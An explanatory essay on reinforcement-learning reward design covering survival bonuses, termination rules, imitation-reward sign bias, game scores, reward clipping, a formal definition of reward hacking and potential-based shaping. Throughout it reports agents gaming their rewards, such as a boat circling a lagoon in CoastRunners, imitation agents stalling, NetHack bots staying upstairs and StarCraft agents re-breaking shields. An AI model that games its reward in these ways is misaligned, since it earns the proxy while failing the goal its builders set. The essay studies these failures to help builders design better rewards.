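
In this example, walking becomes worthwhile with a bonus of 1 once the figure falls less than about once in 99 steps, and with a bonus of 5 once it falls less than about once in 495. Early in training, the figure falls much more often than that, so it learns to stand still and never practices walking enough to make it worthwhile.

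Reda and colleagues say that the figure falls forward when there is no bonus because the basic gait becomes too difficult to discover. Lunging forward gives the figure some speed immediately, whereas its first attempts at walking are slow. Suppose that a lunge earns 3 points a step for 10 steps before the figure falls, and a clumsy shuffle earns 1 point a step for 30 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lunge is worth 29 points and the shuffle 26. A bonus of 1 point a step raises the lunge to 38 and the shuffle to 52, so training now favours the shuffle, which could develop into walking.

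The right bonus size also depends on how the agent controls its body. In most of these simulations, the policy sets the force at each joint. Reda and colleagues also tried letting the policy choose target angles while a simple controller supplied the forces. One fixed set of angles can hold a standing pose, so the agent can easily find that pose and collect the bonus for keeping it. Walker2D got stuck this way more than the other figures. The team had to train it from a wider range of starting postures for 180,000 steps before returning to the normal start.

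These results come from one learning algorithm, and the comparison of bonuses covers only one figure. Reda and colleagues cite two 2018 studies, one by Henderson and colleagues and one by Mania, Guy and Recht, in which survival bonuses could trap certain algorithms in poor solutions, so the problem is not limited to this experiment. The values 0, 1 and 5 have no special meaning elsewhere, because whether a bonus is large or small depends on the other rewards, the discount factor and the risk of falling.

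Builders of real robots still use survival bonuses. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that lets humanoid robots, including two Boston Dynamics Atlas models, walk in a human style while a person steers them. In the first stage of training, a simulated robot imitates recordings of human movement. Its reward has a term for matching the recording, a term that encourages smooth and physically feasible movement, and a constant positive reward at every step to discourage ending the episode early. The second stage, which trains the robot to follow speed commands, also includes this constant reward.

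In the first stage, the constant bonus rewards the robot for keeping the episode going. The matching term penalizes deviations from the recording, and the episode ends if the robot deviates too far. If the penalties outweighed the other rewards, the robot could stop them by deviating on purpose. The robot couldn't collect the bonus for long by standing still, because the recorded person keeps walking and the robot would soon be too far from the recording.

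### What counts as falling

A walking robot does not die, so the builder has to decide what ends its episode. Simulations of walking usually reset the figure when its torso drops below a minimum height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the cutoff, a figure might walk well for ten seconds, then fall and thrash about on the ground, losing points for wasted effort. The algorithm rates each action by the rewards that follow, so the lost points would lower the rating of the good steps.

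In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed the height limit from a simulated humanoid to see what the rule had been excluding. They wanted to find as many different ways of moving as possible, and classified each gait by the proportion of time each foot touched the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, so that it seemed to glide. Its feet hardly touched the ground, though the researchers had assumed that a proportion of zero was impossible because a walker has to put its feet down.

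This experiment shows that a fallen humanoid can still travel, so the physics alone doesn't force it to walk upright. The height limit had been part of how the task defined walking. Because Batra and colleagues' method rewards variety, the experiment doesn't show how often an agent trained only to move forward would travel this way. An earlier search algorithm found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back to move without using its feet.

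The height cutoff therefore affects which behavior the survival bonus rewards. If the minimum height is too low, the agent can receive the bonus at every step while crouching or crawling. If it is too high, the episode may end during a stumble the agent could have recovered from.

### When the reward comes from imitation

A survival bonus can also appear without anyone choosing to add one. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, and in some methods a program generates the reward. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given action came from the expert. The agent gets a higher reward when its actions look more like the expert's.

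Programmers commonly turn the discriminator's output D into a reward with one of two formulas, both of which rise as the agent gets better at imitating the expert. The first, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so it contains a hidden bonus for survival. The second, log D, is always negative, so it contains a hidden penalty for each step. When the discriminator can't tell the agent from the expert and D is 0.5, the first formula gives +0.69 per step and the second gives −0.69.

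Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that the positive version can favor stalling over finishing even with a perfect discriminator. Suppose the reward is 1 for every action the expert would take and 0 for any other, and the expert reaches the goal in ten steps. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert yields a discounted return of 9.6. Copying only the first nine steps, then alternating between a wrong action and a right one without ever reaching the goal, yields 54. They derive that stalling gives a higher return than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62, as nearly all values used in practice are.

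They propose a neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when an action looks more like the expert's than the agent's, negative when it looks more like the agent's, and zero at D = 0.5. In the same example, with a reward of +1 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones, copying the expert to finish the task is still worth 9.6 and is now the best choice. Stalling falls to 8.2, and following the expert for nine steps and then ending the episode with a wrong action is worth 7.7.

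Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in five small grid worlds. Two end only when the agent succeeds. In Empty it walks to a goal square, and in DoorKey it must first find a key and open a door. The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door always ends the episode. DistShift has a goal square and lava, and touching either ends the episode.

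They also tried fixing D at 0.5, which made the reward the same on every step and removed any information about the expert. The last method compared, discriminator-actor-critic (DAC) by Kostrikov and colleagues, learns a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of setting that state's value to zero.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
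| Constant, +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant, −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned, always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Learned, neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The two constant rewards give the clearest evidence that the reward's sign matters. When the agent received −0.69 on every step, it solved Empty every time without learning anything from the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalty. With the same reward, it never succeeded in RedBlueDoors, because going straight to the blue door ends the episode sooner than opening the red one first. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues say that the agent went to the nearest door, which would be red about a quarter of the time. They report a success rate of 25% in the text but 38% in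 the table.

With the always-positive learned reward, the agent almost never finished a task, and its episodes ran to the time limit. It had 1,000 recordings of an expert completing the same task in about ten steps, but the incentive to continue outweighed the expert's example.

The advantage of the neutral reward over the always-negative one is less certain. Each figure comes from 60 test episodes, 20 for each of three training runs, so the difference is about two episodes in GoToDoor and about seven in DistShift. The theoretical argument also relies on a perfect discriminator and an agent that can copy the expert. At the start of training, the agent is easy to recognize, so D is low and the neutral reward is mostly negative. It could then encourage early endings, as a step penalty does.

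DAC did poorly in the tasks with several endings. Jena and colleagues attribute this to DAC not distinguishing endings that complete the task from endings that don't. However, they tested their own version of DAC, which collects new experience for each update, while the original reuses old experience.

These biases can make an algorithm look better or worse than it is. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks designed to expose them, adapted from an example by Kostrikov and colleagues. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the other, so it should end the episode.

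Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on both tasks, giving each one recordings of an expert acting correctly. Two of them matched the expert when continuing was right but did worse than random when stopping was right. The third succeeded only when stopping was right. A researcher who tested only one task could have concluded that an implementation had learned to imitate the expert, when it was only biased towards the right episode length.

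### Choosing the constants

A builder can use the formula for a constant reward to check for these problems before training. A bonus of b per step is worth at most b/(1 − γ), so the reward for finishing has to exceed that amount, which is 100 when b = 1 and γ = 0.99. Alternatively, the builder can add 100 to the exit's own reward F to make up for the bonuses the agent loses by finishing. Leaving at once is then worth F + 100, while waiting one step and then leaving is worth 100 + 0.99·F, so even a small positive F makes leaving at once the better choice.

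If there is a step penalty, the builder can increase the penalty for death. In the earlier example, a death penalty of 3 would be enough to keep an agent walking if it knows there is a goal 100 steps away, since the return from walking there is −2.7. An agent that has not found the goal expects a return of −10 from staying alive, so the penalty has to exceed 10 to keep it exploring. But a very large penalty can make an agent too cautious. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 500 for falling discourages Walker2D from taking risks about as much as a bonus of 5 per step, and with that bonus it learned to stand still.

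It may be simpler to remove the step penalty. Discounting already favours speed: with a discount factor of 0.99, a goal worth 10 has a value of 6.1 from 50 steps away and 3.7 from 100. Without the penalty, the agent never gains by dying.

Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest making all rewards positive and ending the episode on failure, which avoids tuning a bonus or a penalty. They convert each cost c into a reward of e^(−c), which is 1 when the cost is zero and approaches 0 as the cost grows. For the pendulum, this removed the incentive to end the episode early, but it made optimization less efficient in a related test. The reward also has separate terms for angle and effort, so a pendulum hanging motionless would still receive the maximum reward on the effort term if the episode did not end first.

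Their suggestion suits balancing and walking, where an early end is always a failure. It would be a poor choice for the grid worlds of Jena and colleagues, where the agent has to end the episode to succeed and positive rewards led to almost no successes. Many games can end in either failure or success, since a player can fall into a pit or reach the exit. A single constant can't make an agent avoid the pit and seek the exit, so the builder has to give the two endings different rewards.

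A builder can also train an agent on the constants alone, as Jena and colleagues did by fixing D at 0.5. If that agent runs to the nearest hazard or stays in a corner until time runs out, the other rewards will have to overcome the incentive to do so.

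## Using the game's score as the reward

A builder who doesn't want to choose bonuses and penalties can use the game's own score, as the Arcade Learning Environment does. The reward at each step is then the number of points the player just gained, so the undiscounted rewards in an episode add up to the final score.

Game designers write scoring rules for people who already know the aim, but a learning algorithm is given only the points. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay on reinforcement learning, notes that anything left out of the reward has a weight of zero. If crossing the finish line earns no points, the reward gives the agent no incentive to cross it.

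### CoastRunners

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was using Universe, its software for measuring and training agents, on a motorboat racing game called CoastRunners. Most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progressing around the course.

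The team assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

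According to OpenAI, the boat scored more by circling in the lagoon than it could have by completing the course normally. Circling was therefore a better strategy for earning reward than finishing the race, and discounting doesn't explain why the agent chose it. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

DeepMind (2020) later described the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward to guide the agent towards the goal. In OpenAI's own account, the points were the game's score. If that is right, the team used the reward that came with the game rather than designing a bad one.

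Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. The agent could learn from recordings of people playing, since nearly all of them would try to finish the course. People could rate the agent's episodes, and a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish it. They warned that this third approach could fail too, because an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where it was dangerous. They did not report trying any of the three on CoastRunners.

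### When a loop is worth more than finishing

Suppose a boat in a race can earn 1 point per step indefinitely by circling through targets. Finishing gives 500 points and ends the episode, and the finish line is 200 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever has a discounted value of 100 points. Heading for the finish has a value of 500 × 0.99^200, or about 67 points, so the agent circles.

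| Change to the race | Value of circling | Value of heading for the finish | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 67 | Circle |
| Three targets that never reappear | 3 | 67 | Finish |
| Finish pays 1,000 | 100 | 134 | Finish |
| γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 409 | Circle |
| γ = 0.999 and the race ends after 400 steps | 330 | 409 | Finish |

Stopping the targets from reappearing is the most reliable fix. The agent would still collect all three before leaving, because they are worth about 3 points and the delay loses it about 2, but it would then race.

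A larger reward for finishing leads the agent to leave the loop only if it is large enough for the agent's distance from the finish. The reward has to exceed about 746 points from 200 steps away and about 2,039 from 300. With a reward of 1,000, an agent that comes across the loop more than 229 steps from the finish will still stay in it.

Lengthening the agent's horizon without other changes makes the problem worse, even though the agent seems to be neglecting a large reward because it is far away. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the value of finishing by six, but the value of circling by ten. No discount factor makes finishing worth more than circling in this race. The two options come closest at about γ = 0.995, where circling is worth 200 and finishing about 183.

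The longer horizon does help if the race also has a deadline, because the loop can then yield only a limited number of points. With 400 steps and γ = 0.999, heading straight for the finish earns more than circling until time runs out. But the agent can do better by circling until about 200 steps remain and then racing to the line, finishing as late as possible for a discounted return of about 516. The program must report the deadline as a termination, because with a truncation the loop would be worth 1,000 again.

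### NetHack

In CoastRunners, a builder could have replaced the score with a reward for finishing. A reward for finishing is much harder to use in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987. The player has to descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor and return to the surface. A player who dies starts again in a newly generated dungeon. In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report that winning games last hundreds of thousands of steps and that, to their knowledge, no program had ever won the version they used.

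An agent rewarded only for winning would therefore receive zero in every episode and learn nothing. Even if it won occasionally, the reward would have little influence on its early moves. With a discount factor of 0.9999, which gives a horizon of 10,000 steps, a win 100,000 steps away keeps less than 0.005% of its value.

Smaller mistakes can also take a long time to show. Vladislav Kurenkov, who leads a new open project to solve NetHack, says in Kommersant's *Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ* ("Open source is what remains after closed AI") that hunger is the second most common cause of death for his team's bots, with more than a thousand cases. The bots die because they failed to secure food several thousand moves earlier.

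The score gives the agent much more frequent feedback. *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, lists killing monsters, identifying objects, eating, and collecting gold and items among the ways to earn points. Going deeper into the dungeon also raises the score. Hambro and colleagues consider the score a reasonable sign of good play, since winning human games average 6.98 million points. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score possible.

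### Staying upstairs

Hambro and colleagues ran a NetHack competition in 2021 that drew 631 submissions. They ranked entries first by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. No program won a game, so the median score decided the order.

Ranking by median score rewards consistency. A program that scores 2,000 in every game by staying near the surface ranks above one that scores 1,000 in 60% of its games and 50,000 in the rest, even though the second program's mean is 20,600. The competition also made programs play every type of character, including weak ones such as the Tourist and the Healer, so a team could gain most by improving its worst games.

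Some teams responded by keeping their characters on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. Some also ended games early once they reached a certain score, which saved computing time. Staying near the surface limited the food supply, and Hambro and colleagues think this is partly why starvation was such a common cause of death. They concluded that many teams had put scoring points ahead of making progress towards winning.

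The teams, not a learning algorithm, found this loophole, and the top three programs were entirely hand-coded. But in trying to win the competition, the teams had much the same incentive as an agent that learns from the score, and they reached a solution similar to that of the boat in the lagoon.

The winning program, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, only a little above beginner level. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) analyses 3,402 of its games. In some, the program spent a very large number of turns on the first level and avoided going further down before the game ended. In others, it descended quickly, reaching as far as level 11.

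*BALROG* replaces the score with a measure of progress based on records of human games. For each dungeon level and each experience level, its developers calculated how often players who reached it went on to win. An agent's progress is the higher of the figures for the dungeon level and the experience level it reached, with 0% for the starting levels and 100% for winning. Agents no longer benefit from collecting gold on the upper dungeon levels, but they can still make progress there by fighting and gaining experience. Agents can also exploit other measures of success in NetHack. In a case from Dharna and colleagues, an agent's reward counted a hallucination as success.

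In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, with the change in score as the reward, then measured the models' progress and the deepest level they reached. The models chose individual game commands in one version and, in another, chose from 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring, fighting or going down the stairs.

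| Model and controls | Score before and after training | Deepest level, on average | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, single commands | 22 → 203 | 1.1 → 1.5 | 0.1% → 1.5% |
| Qwen, single commands | 36 → 335 | 1.2 → 1.5 | 0.3% → 1.9% |
| Llama, skills | 178 → 550 | 2.5 → 4.9 | 1.6% → 3.5% |
| Qwen, skills | 216 → 675 | 2.5 → 5.5 | 1.5% → 4.4% |

With single commands, both models raised their scores about ninefold but barely went any deeper. They probably gained most of the points by fighting near the surface, which would also explain why their progress rose. With skills, they went much deeper under the same reward. This suggests that the harm from using the score depends partly on which points the agent can easily reach. A model that can descend with one decision soon learns that going deeper raises its score, but one that has to find and reach the stairs step by step may meet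 monsters first and learn to get points by fighting them.

The best agent in this study, which learned from a stronger model's games before reinforcement learning, averaged 5.3% progress. Cupiał and colleagues say their results do not come close to solving the game. Their episodes stopped after 5,000 steps, which is far too few for a normal win.

Larger models do better, but researchers still often measure them by score. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let six models play ten new games at a time and revise their own notes and tools between rounds, without changing the models themselves. Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 in the first three rounds to about 6,000 in the last five of 41. The other five models changed little or got worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had improved the most efficiently at board games, fell from about 570 to 420.

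These scores can't be compared with those from 2021 because Singh and colleagues gave the models an expert guide and always used a Valkyrie, one of the strongest characters. One in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries had already scored more than 30,000. An average of 6,000 is also only about half the lowest possible winning score.

### Reward clipping

Scores cause another difficulty when researchers train the same algorithm on many games, because games use different scales. A point in Pong changes the score by 1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. The 2015 DQN agent had to learn dozens of games with identical settings, so its developers used reward clipping, which lowered every reward above 1 to 1 and raised every reward below −1 to −1.

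The size of the rewards affects how much each training step changes the network. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that with ordinary gradient descent, doubling the learning targets quadruples the changes to all but the last layer, so targets a thousand times larger would produce changes a million times larger. A learning rate that suits Pong could therefore wreck the network in a high-scoring game, and a Pong agent would learn almost nothing at a rate low enough for that game.

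Without reward clipping, the typical size of the gradients, which determine how much the network changes, varied more than a millionfold across 57 Atari games, even after leaving out the most extreme 5%. Clipping reduced the range to a little under ten-thousandfold.

Learning can fail badly without reward clipping. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), standard agents trained on 57 Atari games without clipping learned nothing on at least half of them. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), a standard learner called A2C scored 0.993 on a small game called Catch. When the researchers multiplied every reward by 1,000, which does not change the best way to play, its score fell to 0.002.

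Clipping changes the best way to play. Most Atari rewards are larger than 1, so the agent maximizes how often it scores, regardless of the size of each reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, van Hasselt and colleagues list a pellet at 25 points and a ghost at 100 or more, but after clipping each is worth 1. Suppose the player could eat five pellets in the time it takes to catch a 400-point ghost. The ghost is worth more in the game's score, 400 points to the pellets' 125, but with clipped rewards it is worth 1 and the pellets 5, so the agent ignores the ghost.

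An agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while one trained on the true scores learned to hunt ghosts and earned more points.

Clipping would also make the problem in the invented boat race much worse. The loop would still give 1 point per step, but the reward for finishing would drop from 500 to 1, so heading for the finish would be worth only 0.13. Raising the finish reward would have no effect, because anything above 1 becomes 1. Clipping also shrinks penalties. If a builder adds a penalty of 100 for each lost life, clipping reduces it to 1, which was too small to discourage the risky move in the earlier example.

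To train on true scores, van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art, which rescales the learning targets as training proceeds. It keeps a running estimate of their average, μ, and their spread, σ, and trains the network to predict

(target − μ) / σ

Whenever μ or σ changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. If μ is 0 and σ is 10, an output of 2 means 20 points. If σ then rises to 40, the adjusted layer outputs 0.5, which still means 20 points. Pop-Art reduced the variation in gradient size to less than a factor of 100. In the Catch experiment, it restored the score to 0.996 when rewards were 1,000 times larger, but it did not help when they were 1,000 times smaller.

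Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 Atari games. The median difference was only 0.4%, but scores in individual games changed a great deal, rising sharply in Centipede and Gopher and falling substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

Training on the true score can produce a worse result, as it did in the shooting game Time Pilot. The Pop-Art agent, which was trained on the true score, learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents give too little weight to distant rewards. The Pop-Art agent could not take into account how its strategy would hurt its score later, while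 the other agent happened to learn a strategy that worked well over a whole game.

Clipping is therefore reasonable for a benchmark with dozens of games, because it allows the same settings to be used for all of them, even though it distorts the rewards. For a single game, a developer can instead divide all the rewards by a suitable constant, which keeps the updates manageable and preserves the difference in reward between eating a ghost and eating a pellet.

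### A formal definition of hacking

A score, a clipped score and a count of targets are all proxies for what the builder wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train on a proxy. They compare two reward functions, the proxy and the true reward, by how they rank policies. If J₁(π) is the expected return of policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the second, the pair is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ for which

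J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ improves one return and worsens the other. In CoastRunners, π could be racing to the finish and π′ circling in the lagoon. Circling gets a higher score, but racing does better under a reward for finishing. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their main example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy reward gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of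 rooms scores higher than another under the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

The pair is safe only if the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also act at random, it could always clean the kitchen and clean the bedroom half the time, which earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy and is worth an average of 1.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. The pair is therefore hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more from the proxy but is worth less to the owner.

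Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A constant reward here means one that gives every policy the same return, so an agent can learn nothing from it.

The reason is easiest to see if an agent can pick a policy at random before each episode. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and that each reward is scaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Some third policy gets 0.8 under the proxy and 0.4 under the true reward. An agent that follows the best policy in 60% of episodes and the worst in the other 40% averages 0.6 under both. This mixture is worse than the third policy under the proxy but better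 under the true reward, so the pair is hackable. This can be avoided only if every policy gets the same value under both scaled rewards, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues reach the same result, with a more technical argument, for agents that choose each action from the current state alone.

A useful unhackable proxy remains impossible even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or act almost without randomness. The set of policies must be much smaller. Skalse and colleagues state that such a proxy always exists for a finite set in which at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. If each policy is plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. With only two distinct policies, for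 example, a second reward that distinguishes between them can only rank them as the first does or reverse that ranking.

The theorem is weaker evidence against ordinary game rewards than it may seem. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if no training run would ever produce the two policies that prove it. The definition also treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, so it counts policies that do poorly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking.

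Experiments support this caution. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tests nine deliberately flawed proxies in four environments, including the Atari game Riverraid. According to Skalse and colleagues, training on five of the nine proxies led to reward hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive, because it rules out almost every reward except the true one. The paper argues that a definition should require that the proxy was a reasonable stand-in before training, and that training on it led to a poor result by the true reward. CoastRunners would probably meet both conditions, because one would reasonably expect a player who hits targets along the route to be moving around the course.

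### Whether circling is a mistake

One can object that "hacking" is an unfair name for what the agent did with the boat in the lagoon, because it succeeded at the task the builder set. The rules awarded points for hitting targets, and the agent found a better way to hit them than people had. A person trying to set a high score might do the same.

The objection is right about the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the same point with small test worlds in which the agent receives one reward while researchers judge it by a separate measure it never sees. Two standard algorithms learned to earn the reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measure in the worlds designed to separate the two. The paper says this is to be expected, because the algorithms have no way to handle the difference.

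A high score doesn't show that the agent did what the builder wanted the score to measure. OpenAI, for example, wanted to measure racing. The definition of hackability makes this distinction explicit by always comparing two rewards, the one the agent is trained on and the one the builder wants it to earn. If the builder wants only points, as someone might in Q*bert, the two rewards are the same, and nothing the agent does within the rules counts as hacking.

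An unexpected strategy isn't necessarily a problem. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that broke the conventions of the game. David Silver, who worked on the program, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, which was what its developers wanted. The strategy in the lagoon was also unexpected, but there the score rewarded something other than winning the race.

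A builder can tell whether a higher score reflects better play by recording a second measure that isn't used in training, such as the share of races finished or the deepest dungeon level reached. This measure needs checking throughout training. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

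## Adding rewards for progress, damage and exploration

Some games have no score to train on, and in others the points come too late or lead the agent away from the goal. Developers then add rewards for steps along the way. In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them, an agent facing a tree has to attack it for 60 actions in a row to get one log. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) puts the chance of doing this at random at 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. The paper's goal, a diamond pickaxe, usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. An agent rewarded only for the pickaxe would almost certainly never make one.

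Adding intermediate rewards is called reward shaping, an idea that comes from training animals. In the university lecture *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The trainer can change the rewards as the dog improves, but a training program usually keeps them fixed, so an agent in the dog's place could keep earning the first reward by walking in and out of the closet.

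Parr describes two cases of this kind. A builder who wants an agent to ride a bicycle to a distant goal might add a reward for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may get the most reward by riding in circles. A robot footballer rewarded for reaching the ball may vibrate against it, touching it repeatedly, and never try to score.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

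In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of added reward that avoids the problem. The builder chooses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state, such as the distance covered so far. For a step from state s to state s′, the program adds

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. They proved that for any choice of Φ, the policies that were best before the addition are still the best afterwards.

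Suppose there is no discounting and an agent walks from A, with a potential of 0, to B, with 30, then to C, with 50, and back to A. It receives rewards of 30, 20 and −50, which add up to zero. If the builder had rewarded progress without subtracting anything for the way back, the agent would have gained 50 on each lap.

With discounting, the bonuses over n steps are

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^n·Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

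Each bracket cancels part of the one before, leaving only the first and last terms. A loop back to the start can leave a small gain or loss, because γ^n is below 1. But as the agent keeps playing, γ^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀) on every route, with or without loops, so loops add nothing to the total in the long run.

Parr's proof uses the Bellman equation. Suppose that the new action values are the old ones minus the potential of the current state, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Putting this into the equation with the added reward gives

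Q′(s, a) = E[ r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The last Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, so it can be moved outside the maximum, where it cancels the first Φ(s′). This leaves E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] − Φ(s), which equals Q(s, a) − Φ(s), as supposed. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

The cancellation requires a next action. There is none when the episode ends, so γ·Φ(s′) would remain as a bonus for ending there unless every terminal state had a potential of zero. Suppose an agent starts at column 0 of a level with an exit door at column 40, which gives a reward of 10, and a pit at column 100, which gives none. Both end the episode. If the potential always equals the column number and there is no discounting, the agent receives a total of 50 at the door and 100 in the pit. If the potential is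 zero when the episode ends, the last step subtracts all the progress rewards, leaving a total of 10 for the door and 0 for the pit.

A truncated episode is different. The learner still counts the estimated value of the last state, so that state should keep its normal potential.

The same method can make the earlier survival bonus harmless. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −100 in every state, each step adds 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 to the reward, except the step that ends the episode, which adds 100. This matches the earlier fix of adding 100 to the exit reward, except that the agent must also receive the extra 100 when it dies.

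Potential-based shaping also meets Skalse and colleagues' strict condition for an unhackable reward. It changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policies' ranking stays the same.

The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Then the best action always has an expected shaped reward of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. Nobody has those values before training, but a rough guess can help. For a cart balancing a pole, Parr suggests using minus the pole's angle from upright as the potential, which penalizes tipping long before the first crash.

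A badly chosen potential Φ can slow learning and send the agent exploring in the wrong places. Parr notes that a potential has the same effect as starting the learner's value estimates at Φ, and further training can correct bad starting estimates. Any added reward that isn't based on a potential changes the best policy in some environment, though not necessarily in the builder's own.

Parr also says that people sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the added reward. If the learner still discounts, the rewards for gaining and then losing potential don't fully cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gains 50 points of potential and loses them ten steps later keeps 50 − 50 × 0.99^10, or about 4.8 points.

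### StarCraft's regenerating shields

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a benchmark for cooperative agents, set in small StarCraft II battles. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is within that unit's range. The game's built-in computer player controls the enemy.

In the benchmark introduced by *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the aim is to win as many battles as possible. The paper offers a sparse reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, but recommends a default that also rewards damage and kills. The usual settings, listed in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), give 10 points for a kill and 200 for winning the battle, on top of the points for damage. The environment then scales the rewards so that an episode should yield at most 20, according to *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022).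 The examples below use the unscaled points.

Units of the Protoss race have a shield that attackers must destroy before they can reduce the unit's health. Lost health does not return, but the shield slowly regenerates, which allowed the exploit mentioned earlier. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create SMAC, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units so they could break the same shields again.

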